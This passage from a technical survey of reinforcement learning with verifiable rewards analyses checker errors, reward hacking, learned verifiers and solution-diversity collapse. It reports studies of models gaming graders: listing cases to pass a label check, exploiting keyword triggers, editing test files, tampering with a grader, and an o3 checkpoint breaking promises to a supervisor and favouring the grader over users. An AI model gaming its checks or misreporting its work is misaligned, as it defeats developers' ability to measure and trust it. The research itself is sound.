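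Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the others used it, but the pattern is less clear than that. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Both Olmo 3 models, open models known to have been trained with RLVR, never used the shortcut, and neither did GPT-5 Mini at low effort. The Ministral models, which learned to reason without RLVR, wrote valid logical syntax only about half the time, so they had fewer chances to pass any check.

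Difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern either. GPT-5 failed to find a genuine rule on about 125 of the hard tasks but listed cases on only one of them. GPT-5 Nano failed on about 242 and listed cases on 184. GPT-4.5 Preview failed slightly more often than GPT-5 Nano but never listed cases. More reasoning effort made GPT-5 Mini use the shortcut more often, but it also raised the share of genuine rules from 8 to 44 percent.

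Helff and colleagues found stronger evidence in a training experiment. They took a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that had not yet gone through RLVR and trained two copies for about 500 steps each, rewarding one with the original label check and the other with the check with new names. In the first run, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the label check score kept rising while the renamed check score leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run, the two scores stayed nearly equal throughout.

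The finished Olmo 3 model of the same size, which had gone through its normal RLVR, used the shortcut on none of the 1,000 tasks. So the loophole in this check, rather than RLVR in general, seems to have caused the behavior. However, each check was tested in only one run, and both runs used a small model.

A list of cases can still pass the changed check. A model could describe each eastbound train by its properties, such as "a short red car followed by a long blue one", and join the descriptions with "or". This list would pass because the renaming doesn't change the properties. Testing the answer on new trains would catch many such lists, and so would limiting the length of the rule.

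### Hacking or a badly set task?

The designers arguably set the task badly. The prompt asked for a rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones, and a list of names does that. A model that can't find the pattern may offer the list as the best answer it has. The commercial models' reasoning was hidden, so the experiment doesn't show that they intended to deceive anyone.

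But the prompt also asked for a rule "capturing the key underlying relational pattern in the train attributes", which a list of names doesn't do. The instructions were adequate, but the check enforced only part of them. This counts as reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the policy earned more proxy reward without doing better at what the designer wanted. The definition doesn't depend on the model's intentions or on who is to blame.

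The distinction affects what a developer should do. In the training experiment, fixing the check removed the problem. But GPT-5 Nano listed cases in an evaluation, where its answer earned no reward. If it acquired the habit in earlier training on other tasks, a better check on this task would expose the habit but not remove it.

### Flawed steps behind correct answers

In mathematics, a right answer reached without the intended reasoning usually lacks a valid argument. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, so an answer checker would reward it. But crossing out the twos in 12/24 gives 1/4 instead of 1/2, so the trick would lose more reward than it gained over a varied set of problems.

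Rewarding correct answers tends to remove methods that often give wrong ones, but it does much less to correct flaws that rarely affect the answer. A model asked for the largest value of an expression might try a few cases, find a pattern and use it without proving that it always holds. In competition problems this often gives the right number, so training does little to teach the model the proof.

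In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give one main reason for going beyond final-answer rewards: a model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They report that models trained on such rewards score close to the maximum in competitions with numerical answers, but often write invalid proofs and tend to approve proofs with obvious logical errors. This evidence is indirect, because writing a proof is a different task from finding a number. Shao and colleagues give no figure for how often a correct numerical answer rests on flawed steps.

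The rate must depend heavily on the task and the model. In Helff and colleagues' hardest tier, it ranged from 0 to about 96 percent of accepted answers. Listing cases is also only one way to skip the reasoning. Some researchers therefore count a response as a success in pass@k only if its reasoning is also sound.

### Rewarding the proof itself

DeepSeek trained the language model DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Its reward comes from a second language model, the verifier, which reads the whole proof without a reference solution. The verifier lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

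To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. They had a model write proofs and had mathematicians score a sample of them. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning, with this reward for a response in the right format:

Reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward had the same weakness as an answer checker. The verifier could give a bad proof the correct score of 0, justify the score with flaws that don't exist, and still receive the full reward, because only the score counted.

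The researchers therefore trained another grader, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws listed by the verifier were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score justified by invented flaws no longer received the full reward. The average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so they are weaker evidence than ratings by mathematicians would be.

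The model that writes the proofs must also assess them. Its proof counts for 76 percent of the reward and its self-assessment for 24 percent. The self-assessment earns credit if its score matches the verifier's and the flaws it lists are real. The table shows the reward when the self-assessment is fully accurate or completely wrong.

| Proof | Model's assessment of its proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
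| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, with the real flaws listed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

Admitting a failure thus earns a higher reward than hiding it. In principle, this creates a loophole like the one with format bonuses. A model could write an obviously bad proof, list its flaws and receive 0.24 every time. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time, and the model recognizes its successes but only half of its failures. The honest attempt then earns an average of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.24, or about 0.16, which is less than 0.24. Shao and colleagues don't report that their model exploited this loophole.

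Given a lot of computation for searching and checking, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier. These results show that a learned grader of reasoning can produce real progress in at least one demanding field.

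### The risks of grading reasoning

The verifier is a learned grader, so the policy may find arguments that the verifier wrongly accepts as rigorous, as policies have done with graders that score each step. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of another verifier that works without reference answers. They report that the share of wrong responses it rejected fell from 68 to 17 percent as the model it was checking grew stronger.

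DeepSeek responded by repeatedly retraining the verifier on new proofs from the improving policy. To label each proof, the team had the verifier analyze it several times and the meta-verifier check any flaws it reported. A proof counted as correct if the meta-verifier confirmed no flaws. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labels entirely, and checks showed good agreement with experts. But if the verifier missed an error in every analysis, the flawed proof would enter the training data labeled as correct. *DeepSeek-R1* had also cited the burden of this kind of retraining as a reason to avoid learned graders.

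A program can check every step if the model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean. This avoids a learned grader, but Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem correctly. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-problem benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, 398 of them proved mechanically. Some statements were trivially true, and others were impossible to prove.

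Because an answer checker ignores the wording of the reasoning, training can let it drift into strange or seemingly meaningless language, which a grader of ordinary prose may not be able to follow. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that RLVR places no limit on this drift, whereas training on example solutions does. In experiments, the drift appeared when models learned reasoning tasks that the base model couldn't already do.

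Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. The reduction may sometimes be small, as it was when DeepSeek rewarded its model for reasoning in a single language. But that reward depended only on the language used, not on whether the reasoning made sense.

### Does training make a model aim at the grader?

A model may also give the intended answer for an unintended reason, because it predicts that the grader will reward it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). In one example, the prompt asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

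*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can hack out of habit, for example by always adding a command that skips difficult tests, without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior, so ordinary tests can't distinguish it from a model that does what its developer intends.

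Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. In the second copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Without the opposing user preference, a model might adopt the grader's style because it assumed that users liked it too. If the first copy used the first style in 90 percent of its programs and the second copy used it in 20 percent, the 70-point gap would measure how strongly the model favors the grader's preference over the users'.

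The team applied this method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training on average across 14 coding tests, though the growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law.

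They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
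| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it was trained on the documents. Documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task therefore had little effect, but those in which it rewarded honesty made the model mostly keep its promise. Results were similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports.

These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Evidence closer to RLVR comes from two other models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding problems with automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Because both models had learned to cheat, this doesn't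 show that RLVR with a sound checker has the same effect.

Siding with the grader on such tests also doesn't show that reward is a model's overall goal. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one reader argued that o3 probably wants to "solve the task" only in certain coding contexts, and would not seize control of its own reward if it could. The reader still thought reinforcement learning might make more capable models seek reward, at least in part. Højmark and colleagues' definition fits this view because it covers any model whose behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader, whatever its final goal.

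*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) describes a course project that tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3. Olmo 3 suits this because its developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear, which counts against the idea that RLVR always produces reward-seeking, but it is hard to say how strongly. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may only reflect a poor setup.

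Olmo 3 may also have had too little RLVR for the effect to emerge. Its 32-billion-parameter successor, Olmo 3.1, differs only in having had about three more weeks of RLVR. According to *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence through Training of Olmo 3*, this extra training roughly doubled how often the model remarked that it was being tested. The number of shortcuts in Helff and colleagues' train tasks also rose, from 0 out of 1,000 for Olmo 3 to 13 out of 1,000 for Olmo 3.1.

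## Which checker errors training amplifies

A checker's error rate poorly predicts how much harm it does in training. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve 87 percent of its arithmetic problems even with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random. The same model solved only about 2 percent after training with another checker, which accepted at most about 15 percent of wrong answers at the start.

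The first checker's errors were random. A random error depends only on whether the response is right or wrong, so its rate stays the same throughout training. A systematic error also depends on some other property of the question or response, such as a keyword. The policy may learn to produce or avoid that property, which changes the error rate.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong response, and b the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a correct one. A wrong response then earns an average reward of a, and a correct one earns 1 − b. With a true reward of 0 or 1, both cases fit one formula:

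Average reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant a and leaves the factor J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is the probability that the checker accepts a correct response minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that ignores correctness.

GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards that the faulty checker gives. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is then J/σ.

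Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, measured both error rates for a rule and for a language-model judge on 500 problems from MATH. The table applies the formulas to these rates, as Gupta and Joshi report them, for large groups in which a quarter of the responses are correct.

| | Faultless checker | Rule | Language-model judge |
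|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0% | 33.6% |
| False-negative rate | 0% | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| J | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Share of responses accepted | 25% | 22% | 46% |
| Gap between average advantages | 2.31 | 2.15 | 1.01 |

The rule keeps 93 percent of the faultless checker's gap, and the judge keeps 44 percent. More than half of the responses the judge accepts would be wrong. Training would still favor correct responses on average, because the judge is more likely to accept a correct response than a wrong one. All of this assumes that the judge's errors are random, which is doubtful for judges that a stock phrase can fool.

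### What happens as J nears zero

Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation for the share of wrong responses, p. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, it is:

Rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every term other than J is positive, so wrong responses die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, training does not push the policy in either direction.

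To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. The model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems before training. The results after 1,410 steps are averages over five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
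| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model hardly changed at J = 0 and lost nearly all of its ability at J = −0.1. At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula suggests that this is because accepting many wrong answers makes the rewards more variable. When only 12.8 percent of responses are correct, the gap J/σ is 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. The difference is smaller in the groups of eight used here, since about 73 percent of them would contain no accepted response under the heavy false negatives. Once most responses are correct, false negatives leave the smaller gap. Rad and colleagues cite their results for late training as evidence that false positives do more harm, but those results suggest the opposite.

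*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found even greater tolerance in mathematics. Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems, using proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO, and flipped the rewards for all responses to a randomly chosen share of questions. With 40 percent of questions flipped, J is only 0.2, yet the model improved from about 5 percent to a best score of 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a 500-problem benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. At 50 percent flips, where J is zero, training failed. Gupta and Joshi report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed at 30 percent, although J was still 0.4.

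The Qwen result may reflect the model more than the effect of noise. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and gave a reward of 0.025 for each stock reasoning phrase, such as "First I need to". The model still reached 70.2 percent before its reasoning began to loop and left no space for an answer. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which completely random rewards raised a related Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse.

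Researchers disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the Qwen model had seen the MATH-500 benchmark during its original training. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. A high Qwen score on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that a noisy reward taught the model anything.

### Slower learning or a worse model

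If J is positive, Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that noise slows learning without changing the final result. At J = 0.5, training should need roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise. Their runs were too short to test this.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation can make up for noisy rewards by training two small Qwen models on GSM8K with increasing numbers of rollouts per problem. The accuracy gap caused by the noise persisted. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that, in its setting, corrupted rewards lead to a strictly worse policy.

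A KL penalty can account for part of the disagreement. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, and noise weakens the reward signal that works against it. Accuracy therefore settles at a lower level than it would with a clean reward, and more training steps don't raise it. Rad and colleagues derive this result, and their prediction of full recovery applies only without the penalty. A developer with a fixed budget also has to stop training at some point, so noise that only slows learning still lowers the final accuracy.

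Random errors at the same rate can also be distributed differently within a group of rollouts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. Flipping all the verdicts for a group together, 10 percent of the time, gave a final average reward of 0.883 under the correct tests, compared with 0.884 without noise. Flipping the verdicts for individual rollouts at the same rate gave 0.863, and flipping individual test results gave 0.852. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

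Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct. Flipping the whole group turns every reward into 0, so the advantages stay at zero and the flip has no effect. Flipping one rollout gives it an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, so training penalizes a correct rollout. If rollouts are flipped individually at a 10 percent rate, 57 percent of such groups would contain at least one flip. In a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts, flipping the whole group reverses every advantage. If a fraction f of these groups is flipped, the average signal is 1 − 2f times the clean one. Lv and colleagues had assumed that flipping single rollouts would be milder than flipping whole groups.

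Plesner and colleagues report losses of less than one point for whole-group flips of up to 20 percent and about two points at 30 percent. The uncertainty is larger than these losses. At 20 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true reward:

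Corrected reward = (reward − a) / J

For the language-model judge above, the backward correction of Cai and colleagues would give an accepted response a reward of +1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. These rewards average to exactly 1 over correct responses and 0 over wrong ones. The two rewards differ by 1/J, which is a weakness when J is small. At J = 0.1 they differ by 10, so a single checker error changes the update greatly.

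Applying the correction before GRPO's normalization would have no effect, because subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves the advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues apply it after normalization. Egashira and colleagues consider this effectively a change in learning rate, which fits the idea that random errors mainly slow training.

Cai and colleagues' second method, the forward correction, reweights the terms of the update so that its average direction matches the one an error-free checker would give. It needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10 percent of the rule's rejections. In a test where the rule rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the two methods scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than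 the rule alone.

Both methods assume that all wrong responses are equally likely to be accepted and that all correct ones are equally likely to be rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that broke this assumption by replacing reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. In that study, the forward correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

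### Planting systematic errors in a perfect checker

Real checkers seldom err at random. To compare random errors with systematic ones, Egashira and colleagues needed a task with a perfect checker, to which they could add errors in controlled ways. They chose sums of three to six decimal numbers from a library called Reasoning Gym, like the sum in the table of eight rollouts. A program can generate endless new sums, so the policy never saw the same one twice.

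The researchers trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward. Each step used 64 problems with four rollouts each. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent when trained with an error-free reward. A copy of the checker with errors added supplied the training reward, while the faultless original measured the true reward.

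The researchers distinguish four outcomes. A run is ideal if the checker makes practically no errors. In a delay, the true reward lags behind that of the ideal run but eventually comes close to it. In a plateau, the true reward rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, the true reward falls, sometimes to almost nothing. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
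|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| Faultless | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects responses with a displayed equation | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
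| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

When the checker rejected half of OLMo3's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points short at the end of training, so "delay" understates the harm. The plateaus also make training look more effective than it was, because untrained Qwen already got 53.3 percent right when the researchers sampled its more likely tokens more often.

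The near-miss checker shows how a plateau arises. By about step 50, almost all of the policy's answers were within 10 percent of the right one, so the checker accepted almost every response. Responses in the same group then received the same reward, the advantages fell to zero, and training no longer pushed the policy to get the last digits right.

Egashira and colleagues then removed half of the accepted range, so that the checker accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This reduced false positives at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo3. A one-sided range teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate, rather than rewarding rough accuracy as a two-sided range does.

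The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiments with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model.

### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

The keywords "Certainly!" and "python" both guaranteed a reward, but when the policy learned to use each one, it also produced the kind of text in which that word usually appears. A response that begins with "Certainly!" usually goes on to solve the problem, so the policy kept doing the arithmetic. Once every response began that way, all of them earned the reward and learning stopped. With "python", the policy replaced the arithmetic with made-up program output.

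Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call the conditional advantage. They compute the advantages that a faultless checker would give and average them over the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average true advantage of the responses containing trigger t

In the table of eight rollouts, only rollout 8 contains Python code, so C("python") equals that rollout's true advantage, −0.58. If rollouts 1, 2 and 3 had begun with "Certainly", C("Certainly") would be (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3, or +0.96. A positive value means responses with the trigger are better than average.

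The researchers tested this idea with three-word phrases, which are tied more closely to particular behavior than single words. They took phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of OLMo3's responses before training and trained about 60 separate models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. These four show the range:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
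|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that went with good answers led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because the policy learned them along with correct arithmetic. Phrases that went with bad answers were disastrous only when common. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt's instructions over and over without giving an answer. "Let me verify" disappeared, probably because correct responses without the phrase also earned the reward and outnumbered the wrong ones that had it, so training reinforced them faster.

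J measured before training does not predict this. Even if every response containing "reason step by" had been wrong, the false-positive rate at the start would have been about 15 percent and J about 0.85. The checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a lower J, 0.5, but did far less harm. J describes only the policy it was measured on, and as training made the phrase more common, the false-positive rate rose toward 1 and J fell toward zero.

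The same error can also ruin one model's training without affecting another's. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were faultless. The two base models adopted the trick only if it worked reliably. When the checker accepted "python" only half of the time, neither model exploited it. At 80 percent, the Qwen base model's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. Correct arithmetic always earns the reward, so a policy that gets more than 80 percent of the sums right earns more by solving them than by using a trick that works 80 percent of the time.

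Some systematic errors are hard to trigger. When the checker accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30 percent and the errors only delayed training. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Escaping a ban on English

False negatives give the policy the opposite incentive, to avoid whatever triggers them. Under the ban on English described earlier, the false-negative rate began near 100 percent but fell quickly once Qwen had switched to Chinese and OLMo3 had learned to confuse the language detector. As a result, accuracy improved only later in training.

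Egashira and colleagues also combined this ban with the "Certainly" loophole, with the ban taking precedence. Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from writing "Certainly", and was only delayed, while OLMo3 collapsed completely. Studying each error in a checker separately therefore isn't enough to predict their combined effects.

If a checker rejects every correct answer of some type, such as all answers that are sets, the policy can't earn a reward by rewording its correct answers, so it learns nothing from those problems.

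### Using a faultless checker now and then

Developers can sometimes afford a much better check on a small part of the training data, such as review by an expensive model. Egashira and colleagues simulated this by alternating between the damaged checker and the faultless one. When they used the faultless checker on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use it on every second step.

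The loophole remained open in most of these runs, and the policy still learned to use it. The policy combined the trigger with correct arithmetic, so the damaged checker accepted every answer and produced no update. All the learning then came from the steps that used the faultless checker. This works as long as the trigger is compatible with a correct answer, and the developer has to keep using the faultless checker.

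### Leaky unit tests that did little harm

Planted errors may be easier to exploit than the ones that occur in practice. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false positives in unit tests that developers use. The programming collection MBPP has about three tests per task, and these accept some wrong programs. A later project, MBPP+, added about a hundred tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the added tests in another five.

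Reward during training was 8.4 points higher with the leaky tests. On new tasks, scored with the added tests, the model trained on the leaky tests was 0.2 points worse. The upper confidence bound on this loss was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest loss that would count as harmless.

The errors did not become much more common during training either. In the first quarter of training, 14.5 percent of rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 15.2 percent in the last. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these failing programs and found that about 48 percent were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the added tests or unclear task descriptions.

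These errors are systematic, since the same wrong program passes every time, but a program that wrongly passes the tests for one task doesn't help with the next, whereas "python" worked on every problem. False positives made up 46 percent of the rewarded programs on tasks whose tests Zhang had identified as leaky before training, and 2 percent on the rest. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, so training with these tests mostly left old errors uncorrected rather than adding new ones.

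Training had opportunities to reinforce wrong code. In about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so only wrong programs received a positive advantage. On new tasks of the leaky kind, the model trained on leaky tests improved 1.6 points less, although this result did not replicate clearly in two other small models. A larger model or a longer run might find a trick that works across tasks, such as recognizing which cases the tests leave out.

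Zhang's method of finding leaks takes little enough computation to use routinely. It samples 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the added ones. Ranking tasks by this count closely matched which tasks later received the most undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Why it usually helps that rules reject too much

Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers (false negatives), and most of the evidence suggests that this is better than accepting wrong ones (false positives). A policy can exploit false positives to earn reward without answering correctly, but one that learns to avoid false negatives must still give correct answers. False negatives do slow training, however, and can lower final accuracy.

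Random errors are a partial exception to the rule that false negatives are safer than false positives. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, OLMo3 did worse when the checker rejected half of the correct answers than when it accepted half of the wrong ones. False negatives are safer mainly because the policy can't gain reward from them, and that advantage matters only when the errors are systematic.

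Rules can also err by accepting wrong responses. A rule that tests something other than the answer, such as the labels on Helff and colleagues' trains, can accept responses that don't do the intended task. Unit tests accept any program that fails only on untested inputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a trial of an automated attacker on a sample of software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. In 28.5 percent of them, the attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests.

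An error in the answer key makes the rule both reject the right answer and accept a wrong one. When researchers replaced answers in the key with the model's own wrong answers, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10 percent of the answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. A better matching rule can't fix these errors, so someone has to check the key.

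The worst results came from tasks where the policy could edit the program that graded it. Gupta and Joshi report that one small model, Phi-4-mini, eventually tampered with its grader in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solved 1.2 percent of the problems. Using a rule-based grader did not prevent this, because the policy could rewrite the grader.

A learned grader can err mostly by rejecting correct responses. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, rejected 39.2 percent of correct responses and accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong ones. Its J of 0.59 is well below the 0.90 of the rule in Cai and colleagues' test, but its errors were mostly of the safer kind, at least on a fixed set of responses.

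Developers choosing between checkers get conflicting advice. Rad and colleagues recommend estimating J early and not training at all if it is zero or less. Others recommend prioritizing precision, though Plesner and colleagues caution that their experiments with unequal error rates can't show whether precision matters more than recall. For errors that a policy can learn to trigger, estimates of J and precision can both be out of date within 50 steps, so developers have to keep measuring them on the policy's latest responses.

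## Why rewarding only correctness concentrates a model on few solutions

A policy can lose variety even when the checker is always correct. A correctness reward is the same for every mix of correct methods, so random sampling and the update rule determine which methods remain after training.

### Equal rewards for one method and for ten

Suppose a problem can be solved in ten ways. One policy always uses the same method, and another uses all ten equally often. If both always reach the right answer, both earn an average reward of 1.

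The same is true of policies that sometimes fail. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average reward is just the total probability of the correct responses:

Average reward = π₁ + π₂ + … + πₘ

Here π₁ to πₘ are the probabilities that the model solves the problem correctly by each of m methods. Moving probability from one correct method to another doesn't change the sum. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy that gives only correct responses maximizes this objective, however it divides its probability among them. GRPO doesn't distinguish between correct responses either, because it gives all correct rollouts in a group the same advantage, and a more accurate checker wouldn't change this.

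*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that any distribution over correct responses maximizes the objective, so the objective permits collapse but doesn't require it. The paper's claim that the optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response sounds stronger, but such policies are only the extreme cases of these optimal distributions.

If one of the ten methods stopped working, the varied policy would still succeed in 90 percent of its attempts, while the other policy would fail every time if it had relied on that method. Lochab and colleagues prove that splitting attempts evenly among the correct methods gives the best worst-case result when some of them become unusable. The training reward does not increase with this robustness.

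### How sampling favors the more common method

Suppose a policy solves the earlier arithmetic problem correctly by working from left to right in 30 percent of its responses, and by adding the two positive numbers first in another 10 percent. The remaining 60 percent are wrong. In a group of eight rollouts, the left-to-right method succeeds 2.4 times on average and the positives-first method 0.8 times. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.22, but the left-to-right method gets it three times as often.

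A simplified policy shows the effect. It stores one score z for each method and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which language models also use to choose each token:

πⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (sum of exp(z) over all options)

The policy learns by ordinary gradient steps of size η. A rollout with advantage A changes the score zⱼ by ηA(1 − πⱼ) if it used method j, and by −ηAπⱼ if it didn't. Over the whole group, the terms containing πⱼ cancel because the advantages add up to zero. This leaves:

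Change in zⱼ = η × Nⱼ × Aⱼ

Nⱼ is the number of rollouts in the group that used method j, and Aⱼ is the advantage of each of them. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their scores, so for two correct methods it changes on average by:

Change in ln(π₁/π₂) = η × A⁺ × 8 × (π₁ − π₂)

A⁺ is the advantage of a correct rollout. Lochab and colleagues derive this formula for groups of any size. The change is positive whenever the first method is more common than the second. With η = 0.05, it is 0.05 × 1.22 × 8 × 0.20, or about 0.098, which raises the ratio from 3 to about 3.3 in one update. (The formula treats the advantage as constant. Allowing for its variation between groups reduces the change to about 0.09.)

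The table follows the simplified policy for ten updates, using average counts and treating all wrong responses as one option.

| Updates | Left to right | Positives first | Wrong | Ratio of the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 11% | 52% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 65% | 12% | 23% | 5.2 |
| 10 | 83% | 9% | 8% | 8.7 |

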